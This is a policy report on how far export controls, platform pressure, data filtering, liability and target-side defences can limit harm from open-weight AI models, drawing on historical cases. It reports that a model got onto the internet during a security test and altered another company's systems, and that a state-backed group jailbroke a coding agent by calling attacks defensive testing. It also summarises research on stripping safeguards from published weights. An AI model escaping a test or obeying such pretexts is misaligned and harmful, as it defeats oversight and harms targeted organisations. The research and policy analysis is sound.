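Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights. After that, a government can try controlling the companies that supply computing power, since the largest open models need expensive chips, which many customers rent. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes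 that American infrastructure is already helping Chinese models spread. Officials could put conditions on those data centres, but this would not affect people who run smaller models on home computers.

### Chinese models in American companies

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule on publication would not cover their developers. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began to investigate how American companies use these models. They questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer service, programming and taking inventory. The committees published their report on 20 November.

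The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compared the trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress heard a warning about it in 2012, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing a model could be harder in one respect, because anyone can modify it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

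The committees also worried about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it, but the listing doesn't stop anyone from downloading its weights.

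The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Most federal contractors would probably obey, because they are easy to identify and have contracts to lose. Some might not know that a product they had bought contained a Chinese model, so the committees also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in each product. Neither measure would affect criminals, such as the attacker the committees describe who broke into South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

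The committees' other main proposal is an American open-weight initiative, which would give companies an alternative they might choose voluntarily. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter making a similar case for a strong American open ecosystem. Schiffer (2026) argued the same month, in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. An American alternative might reduce dependence on China, but it would also put more capable weights into circulation.

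### Measures against distillation

The House committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation from American models. Companies that host models have tried to prevent this. Since 2024 OpenAI has shown users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful for training a copy. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they are based.

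These measures resemble spam filtering, because a determined customer can open new accounts under false names. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is low enough to pass for a busy customer. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, and when it closes the ones it finds, the companies still have the answers they collected.

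American officials also considered retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Technology companies campaigned against this. Tech Policy Press's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This duty would be easiest to enforce against American developers, which are not the ones accused of distillation.

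### A retreat from open release?

Chinese developers may publish fewer model weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. In October the government announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models.

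Money may push developers in the same direction. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company that has won enough users by giving its models away has less reason to keep doing so. If the leading Chinese developers and Meta all kept their best models private, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen, though users could still run and adapt any model they had already downloaded.

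## What can restrain a model after its weights are published

A developer has little control over copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The developer's best chance to limit harm comes before publication, when it can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. After publication, the remaining restraints act on the firms that host or run copies, the people who use them, and the targets an attacker would use them against.

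### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. After at least one kind, each model answered harmful requests and lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. Five of the models were versions that other researchers had specially hardened.

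Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defences fail after several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, when other researchers test them.

Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. To test it, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers designed a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon:

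1. A program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of documents contained too few of them to need another look.
2. A small language model checked the rest and rejected those it classed as dangerous.

The second check used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and threw out every document the first check had caught, about 8 percent of the total.

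The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about the missing biology when the questions came without a list of possible answers. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with other defences.

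Even so, 10,000 steps are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Obtaining the training text may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that their harmless substitute came from a project that cost over $200,000, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. How good the text has to be is still unclear.

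Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein models, which biologists use to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

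A newer method makes relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data as a harmless test case. Every 50 training steps, they also added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Text needed after filtering alone (tokens) | Text needed after filtering and suppression (tokens) | Ratio |
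|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio rises with model size, which is encouraging because the largest open models are hundreds of times bigger than these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the largest tested model's original training data. These figures are not comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could answer questions.

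Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody supplies with a question. O'Brien and colleagues found a second defence that helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that even perfect filtering does not determine how quickly a model can learn the material later. Filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

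Hacking may be the hardest case, because defenders need to know the same things as attackers. A model that had never read about software flaws would not help programmers much. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

Most leading companies already do some basic filtering of their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But as with music, one unprotected copy can be enough to defeat the protection. If seven developers filter their data and an eighth publishes an equally capable model trained without filtering, people who want the missing knowledge will download the eighth model.

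### Civitai and the card companies

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. Many are small add-ons that teach a general model one subject, such as a particular actress's face. The news site 404 Media repeatedly reported that people used Civitai's models to make pornography of real people without their consent.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money with images of real people (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The processors were not satisfied, and Civitai had to suspend card payments from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Also in May, it banned every model designed to imitate a real person, and blamed the payment firms and new rules in the United States and Europe (404 Media's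 *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

The models soon turned up on other sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) recorded a mass move to CivArchive on 24 April, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. CivArchive stores descriptions of models and links to copies hosted elsewhere, much as BitTorrent websites did for songs, and it publishes no content rules. When Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users coordinated on the chat service Discord and copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, the main host for open models of all kinds, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

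Hugging Face was slow to act. It removed only some of the models after a reporter sent it their addresses (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). A year later the non-profit AI Forensics found that the site still hosted tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

By May 2026, Wang and colleagues had found, on eight sites, 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. About 12 percent of these were still available through CivArchive after the original host had banned them. The total counts each version and copy separately, so there are fewer distinct models. Most were for pornography in general or for copying protected characters, and only 935 were for imitating real people.

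*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether people made fewer fake images of real people after two other events from the same spring. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, closed after a service provider dropped it.

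The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites until that September. They used the sites' other pornographic sections to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the two events. Activity on all three sites stayed at or above that estimate, with no sign of the lasting fall that the law's supporters would have hoped for, and requests for new images increased. On one site the increase began before either event, so the law and the closure cannot explain all of it.

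Card companies had more success against sellers of pirated software who advertised through spam, because those sellers needed to take payments. Civitai also needed card payments, and it changed its rules within weeks, but the people who copied its models to other sites mostly had nothing to sell. Payment pressure can therefore change what a company hosts without removing the files from the internet. It may still put off casual users, who now have to find the models elsewhere.

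Pressure from payment firms also affects people who have done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how these firms pushed game shops to remove titles that few people would defend but that had not harmed anyone. Governments have nevertheless encouraged the firms to do more. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others in 2025 to find and drop sellers of deepfake tools.

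### Companies that run models for other people

Many people use a published model without downloading it. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered online access to 3,930 of the image models in their collection. Such a company can refuse a customer or drop a model, as the developer of a closed model can. An app store can also reject an app built on a harmful model, although the app's maker can usually offer the same service through a website.

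Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in Tech Policy Press that banning a dangerous open model is more practical than people think. Most users would get the model from Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all four companies. He says a ban would leave the model about as accessible as stolen credit card numbers. He concedes that a ban would not reach foreign data centres and proposes cooperation with China to deal with them.

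The argument is weaker for the kind of model that Civitai hosted, because an image model and its add-ons fit on a home computer.

### Liability and risk review

A government can also punish harmful uses of a model instead of restricting the model itself. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images. It applies whichever model made the image, so publishing a model's weights does not create a loophole. The act also requires websites to remove such images when notified, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on the three sites they studied.

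Liability has very different effects on a business and on a criminal. Suppose a company wants to use an open model to advise its customers, and thorough testing costs $50,000. If skipping the tests adds a 1 percent chance of a $10 million judgment,

p × F = 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

and the company will pay for the tests. A fraudster who uses the same model from abroad may have one chance in 10,000 of facing the same judgment. The expected penalty is then $1,000, and even that is too high an estimate because the fraudster could probably never pay $10 million.

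Liability can make lawful users careful, which matters because some harm is accidental. It may also influence developers, since companies that could be sued would prefer models with good test results. It does little to restrain people who choose a model to commit a crime.

Reviewing a model before release would cover both groups, but the US government's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. During a security test in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and the programme would apparently not cover that release.

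Reviewers can test a model with its safeguards removed, which addresses the objection that such reviews are pointless because users can strip the safeguards out. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. Its staff trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

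Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with a shifting baseline. Each release raises the level of danger that the next developer can call normal, so ten small increases could add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A mandatory review with a fixed limit would solve the problem of the shifting baseline, but an American review could not stop a Chinese company from publishing.

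### Protecting the target

A government that can't recall a model may still be able to protect what people would use it to attack. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders and stronger security standards for power grids and other critical infrastructure.

Someone who used a model to design a dangerous virus would still have to make it, and laboratories commonly order DNA from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because DNA is a physical product from a limited number of suppliers, its sale can still be controlled after the design software has spread. Screening adds some cost and delay to honest research, and buyers can avoid it if any supplier fails to screen.

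Banks can protect customers from fraud in a similar way, for example by holding an unusual payment until someone confirms it by telephone. This works equally well whether a person or a model wrote a false invoice. Software is harder to protect, because each user has to install the fixes its maker writes.

All of these defences take time to set up. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it spreads to almost everyone. She advises using that period to prepare, instead of trying to prevent the spread for good. Jamie Bernardi and co-authors had similarly argued in 2024 that as more developers become able to build a given model, controlling its spread becomes less practical, and society should invest more in avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

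The buffer before open models catch up with closed ones can be short. In Britain's hacking tests, a leading open model trailed by only four to seven months. A well-run bank can update its computers in that time, but hospitals may need longer, as the WannaCry attack suggests. To find flaws before attackers do, defenders also need early access to the best models, which Anthropic gave its trusted partners with Mythos.

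The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should take priority over non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a capability in few hands. Non-proliferation fails if any capable developer in the world publishes its model's weights. It also concentrates power in a few companies, so one failure can affect everyone. Defences near the target keep working after the model has spread, and they can often draw on better information. A request to a model for an e-mail from a bank looks the same whether it comes from the bank's marketing department or from a thief, but the recipient's mailbox provider can check where the message came from and how many people have complained about the sender.

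Better security can be worth buying even when it costs far more than the attacks it stops, because its cost should be compared with the damage it prevents. At the prices in Britain's tests, a thousand long attempts to break into a network would cost about $1,200 with the cheaper model. If 10,000 hospitals each spent $50,000 on better security, they would spend $500 million in total. That would still be worthwhile if it prevented $2 billion of damage.

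The objection still holds where no good defence exists or where one failure would be catastrophic. A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and a virus could spread around the world in that time. A woman targeted by a pornographic deepfake has no defence comparable to a software update, because her photographs are already online. In such cases, an imperfect control on the model, or pressure on the sites that host it, may be worth adding to whatever protection the target can get.

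### Do people obey the licences?

Many developers publish weights under a licence that prohibits certain uses, such as building weapons or committing fraud. Anyone who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model, and the developer can sue them, but first it has to find out what they did with a copy on a private computer.

There is little evidence on how well users comply with model licences. In the best-known case, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence banned military use. Özcan and colleagues cite this as a sign that such terms are often hard to enforce. But when a company's lawyers read a licence and choose another model, they leave no public record, so published cases probably make licences look weaker than they are. Large companies have reason to comply, since they are easy to sue and their customers may ask which models they use.

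Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants of open models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Not all of these variants violate a licence, because some licences allow almost any change. But they show that many programmers disagree with the developers about what a model should refuse. Like the users who kept offering songs on Kazaa, the volunteers who saved Civitai's banned models seem to have had their own norm of sharing.

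Norms among developers also look weak when they conflict with a release. In 2025 Meta published its most advanced open-weight models without showing how they compared with the standards in its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. The framework did not require Meta to publish the results, and no agency could demand them.

Better detection could make licences easier to enforce against businesses. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently, and other methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights. A developer could use these techniques to prove that a rival's published model is an unlicensed copy, but not to find out what somebody does with a model in private.

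Some makers of prohibited image models also try to stop others from copying their work, without relying on a licence. Wang and colleagues report that these makers put sensitive words in a model's description so that a stricter site's moderation will deter people from uploading a copy there.

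## Whether the three cases carry over to AI

The law lost much of its force in all three of the older cases, but something different took over each time.

| | Encryption exports | Spam | Shared music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why enforcement failed | Foreign users were out of reach, and one copy of a program could supply them all | Senders hid behind hijacked computers, often abroad | Tens of millions of people copied songs, far more than anyone could sue |
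| What norms did | Engineers favoured strong encryption, which worked against the rule | Shaming failed against people with no reputation to lose | File sharers encouraged one another to share |
| What technical controls did | Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip | Filters and sender checks kept most spam out of inboxes | Locks failed on songs people bought but survived on subscriptions |
| What intermediaries did | Technology companies handed over data they could read | Mailbox providers wrote and enforced their own rules, and banks dropped some sellers | Internet providers blocked websites, which helped a little |
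| What the market did | Companies made strong encryption the default | No lawful product drew spammers away | Streaming won over most listeners |
| What law remained | Bans on a few countries, and reviews of some products | CAN-SPAM, which identifiable companies mostly obey | Copyright, which still binds companies |

Norms did little to support any of the three rules, and in two cases they worked against the rule. Only music had a lawful product that drew people away from breaking the rule. The row on technical controls matters most for AI, because the three cases differ most there.

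### Who wants the control to work

The three cases suggest that whether a technical control lasts depends on whether the person running it wants it to work. Mailbox providers run spam filters on their own servers, and their customers want the spam gone. Copy protection ran on the player of the music buyer, who gained nothing from it. The Clipper chip would have sat inside the telephone of a suspect, who would not have wanted it to work.

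Some of the other controls fit less well. Spotify's subscribers would probably be happy without copy protection, but they put up with it because they need the company's servers for the next song. The same is true of people who play online games. A control can survive against users' wishes if they keep needing something from whoever imposed it. The evidence for any such pattern is weak, since the three cases contain perhaps ten technical controls, and it is easy to find a pattern in ten results once they are known.

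If the pattern holds, the safeguards on a hosted AI model should last fairly well, because they run on the developer's computers and the user has to go through those computers for every answer. Safeguards inside published weights should fail, as they have in tests. The outcome for location checks on chips is harder to predict. A smuggler has a reason to block the check, but a data centre that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chip has a reason to leave it running.

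### The argument from history

Opponents of AI controls often point to earlier technologies that governments failed to contain. Set out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Copying defeated the rules on encryption software and music, because one copy could supply everyone.
2. Capable AI models will become as cheap to copy and run.
3. Controls on AI will therefore fail too.
4. Governments should drop controls that will fail.

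In 2026, defenders of this argument each made part of it. *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute, compared open-weight models to open-source cryptography and asked whether restricting one company's model controls a capability, or only decides who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argued from the chip controls. They noted that Chinese models had drawn closer to American ones during three years of tightening restrictions, and suggested that the restrictions had pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defended a milder version of the last step, that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and do serious unintended harm.

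The first step is right about encryption and music, but the law against spam failed for other reasons. The second is half true already. Anyone with a fast connection can copy a large model in an hour or two, but running it is another matter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each they take up 1,400 gigabytes, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so

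1,400 / 141 ≈ 10 chips

just to hold the model. At the prices Megaspeed paid, ten chips would cost about $340,000. A company can afford that or rent the chips by the hour, but it is a long way from a song on a student's laptop. Smaller models do run on home computers, and they improve every year.

Chips are the clearest exception to the third step, since nobody can download one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them with nuclear material, which is also countable, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that published weights, which have no equivalent in uranium, could undermine a control that acts only on hardware. Hosted models are another exception, because the user never receives a copy.

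The last step is the weakest, because a control that eventually fails may still provide a useful delay. Limits on encryption exports probably delayed strong encryption in browsers and office software by a few years. R Street's own example supports a temporary restriction on AI. Claude Mythos found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it mattered whether Firefox's engineers or criminals could use such a model first.

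The delay can be short. If the developer who compared Zhipu's September model with Mythos Preview was right, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders only about five months. But *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

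Restrictions also do harm, which the benefits of delay have to outweigh. The June order to Anthropic cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning, including people who used the models for defence. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model no border could cut off. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Low prices explain some of that rise, and most of it probably came before the order.

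Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence on chips does not show whether the controls failed. Nobody knows how quickly the gap would have closed without the controls, so they may have slowed China down even though the gap narrowed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts much of their evidence but rejects their conclusion. It predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and proposes combining limits on computing power, limits on the use of models and checks on cloud customers, because evading all three would be harder than evading one.

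### How much leakage is tolerable

If one spam message in a hundred reaches an inbox, the recipient loses a few seconds. The same leakage would be disastrous if each success could lead to an engineered disease. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help in making a dangerous virus, and that each one who gets it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that kills a million people. Without any control,

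expected deaths = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 a year

High stakes affect the argument in two ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse of AI would cause 100,000 deaths a year and that a control would prevent 99 percent of them. The remaining 1,000 deaths a year would make the control inadequate by itself, so a government would need other protection as well. But preventing 99,000 deaths a year is a far stronger reason to keep the control than there is to keep any spam filter.

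The calculation holds only if each person has to get past the control separately, as users of a hosted model do. If the first person to succeed puts an unprotected model online, the other 999 can use it too, and the control has only delayed them.

### States as violators

Spammers and file sharers were private people or small businesses, but the most important violators of the chip controls may be backed or tolerated by a government. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent in attacks on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group had told the model that the work was defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A fine does not deter such a group, and a state can pay for many attempts.

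A state also has more to bargain with than a file sharer. China can restrict exports of minerals that chipmakers need, and in 2025 the United States relaxed some chip controls, reportedly in return for easier access to those minerals. The controls are less stable as a result, because officials can trade them away even when they work. But two governments could also agree on limits and enforce them at home, whereas record companies could not negotiate with 20 million file sharers.

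Few organisations can build the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power is in the United States and China, and they say the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Until one of these organisations publishes its weights, the difficulty for enforcement is therefore reach (s) rather than numbers (N), because American officials can inspect an American developer but not a Chinese one.

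### Whether a lawful product can satisfy the demand

Streaming worked for the record companies because they wanted payment, and subscriptions paid them. The United States, however, wants China to have less computing power. Selling chips lawfully to Chinese companies might put smugglers out of business, but it would also supply the computing power that the export rule was meant to deny them. Lawful sales can therefore replace only part of the rule. If the United States allowed sales of chips a generation old, smugglers would be left with a smaller market for the best ones.

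According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese government has resisted even that offer because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips, although the H200 is better. Listeners chose between Spotify and piracy based on price and convenience, but a government may accept a worse product for years to avoid depending on a rival.

For models, the answer depends on what the user wants. A programmer who is refused one model will usually be satisfied with another, and a cheap hosted model with good safeguards can compete with an unsafeguarded one for that programmer's work. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers has no lawful alternative.

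### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

This report compares encryption, spam and music file sharing because enforcement failed in all three, so they can't show how often technology makes a rule unenforceable. Some controls lasted for decades under similar pressure. One was the embargo run by the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

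CoCom's export controls leaked badly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were trying to steal Western technology. One West German dealer reportedly had more than 75 front companies. In the best-known breach, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West were under export control.

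Even so, the Soviet Union stayed behind. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, from a 1987 report by an expert panel, put the average lag at five to ten years for most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and found no sign that it was closing. The panel thought stealing a few units of most products did little good, because the thieves lacked the factories and skills to copy them. The exceptions were machines that make other machines, such as the precision grinders used for ball bearings. ASML's chipmaking equipment is the obvious modern counterpart.

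CoCom's share of the lag is uncertain. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Later Pentagon figures suggested that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within a decade, so the average may have hidden rapid Soviet gains in the field that mattered most. The Pentagon also estimated the monetary value of what the controls denied the Soviet military, but the panel questioned its estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that Soviet diplomats lobbied hard against the controls, which is indirect evidence that the controls had some effect.

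The main rival explanation is the Soviet economy, in which factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union did more to hold itself back than CoCom did. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom worked for practical purposes. They describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Both pairs expect China to be a harder target. Chinese companies are good at absorbing foreign technology, and America's allies trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet bloc.

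CoCom therefore suggests that a leaky control on hardware can contribute to a lead of several years if the suppliers cooperate and the target is slow to copy. China is much quicker to copy than the Soviet Union was. The National Academies panel also thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. A modern AI supercomputer fits that description, but it consists of thousands of chips that smugglers can carry separately.

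Controls on software have a weaker record. CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, added "intrusion software" to its export control list in 2013. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this the closest precedent for many countries controlling a type of software. Chatham House notes that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware trade grow despite export controls.

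### Banknotes

Cheap scanners and printers made banknotes easier to copy, as computers had done with songs. Counterfeiters used to need large presses and skilled printers, but by the early 2000s many were using inkjets and colour copiers. Canada was hit especially hard, and in 2004 the RCMP, its national police force, counted 470 counterfeits for every million genuine notes.

The rate then fell to 221 in 2006, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*, and to 36 in 2014. The bank's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) reports that the number of counterfeits passed fell another 64 percent over the next ten years. The euro's rate was 14 per million in 2025, among the lowest since its launch, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026).

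Central banks used two kinds of technical control. They made notes harder to imitate, with holograms, colour-changing threads and later polymer, and they persuaded manufacturers to make scanners, printers and image software block copying. Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended* explains that designers hide a digital watermark in the note's artwork. When a user tries to copy the note, the software recognises the watermark, stops and shows a warning. Central banks introduced the system in 2004, and the current contract for it runs to the end of 2029.

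The copying block works against the person using the machine, which seems to contradict the pattern from the three cases. But a manufacturer that includes it loses hardly any customers, because very few people want to copy banknotes. Several leading manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. Record companies, by contrast, were asking people to pay for players that blocked something most of them wanted to do.

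The copying block's effect is hard to judge because it arrived in the same year as Canada's more secure notes, and the Bank of Canada gave most of the credit to those notes and to police who had broken up counterfeiting rings. The controls also needed renewing, as counterfeiters passed more than 63,700 imitations of the newer $100 note in 2008. The Bank later spent nearly $20 million developing polymer notes, and shops and banks spent about $100 million adapting their machines. Counterfeits of the polymer notes at one point numbered only 0.56 per million, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*.

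A counterfeiter who gets past both controls still has to persuade somebody to accept the note. Central banks do not reimburse people who accept a fake, so a shopkeeper has good reason to check. File sharers never faced this obstacle, because the people receiving the songs wanted them. Banknotes therefore suggest an addition to the pattern: a rule can survive easy copying if each copy still has to get past someone who would lose by accepting it.

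Published weights are like songs in that the people who download them want them. But a criminal often uses the model to make something, such as a false invoice or an order for dangerous DNA, that still has to get past someone with a reason to refuse it, as a forged banknote does.

### Predictions

For chips, CoCom is a better guide than music file sharing. The controls will probably keep China's total computing power well below America's through 2028, but they will not keep Chinese companies more than about a year behind the best American models. In 2025 the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026). The prediction depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan continuing to cooperate, and on Chinese factories remaining unable to mass-produce comparable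 chips. If China has more than half as much AI computing power as America by the end of 2028, the prediction about computing power is wrong. If China's best models fall two years behind, the controls are stronger than the older cases suggest.

Compulsory location checks should reduce large-scale smuggling, provided Nvidia stops supplying customers whose chips don't respond to them. If independent estimates of smuggling have not fallen two years after the checks cover most new chips, the pattern does not hold for chips. Some demand will probably move to rented chips and front companies, so a fall in smuggling alone would not show that China had less computing power. Gomes would go further than location checks and have the hardware verify how people use it. That would put the control on the owner's machine, where copy protection failed, so it would last only if the owner still depended on the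 supplier in some way.

Governments will still be able to restrict a hosted model within days, as the United States did in June 2026. But a restriction on a single model is unlikely to last more than a year after someone publishes weights of similar ability, because the developer will be losing customers while others can get the same capability elsewhere. This assumes that the developer is within the government's reach and that officials care about its business. The prediction would be wrong if a broad restriction lasted more than a year after the release of a comparable open model, or if a model stayed widely available to barred users while its developer was trying to comply.

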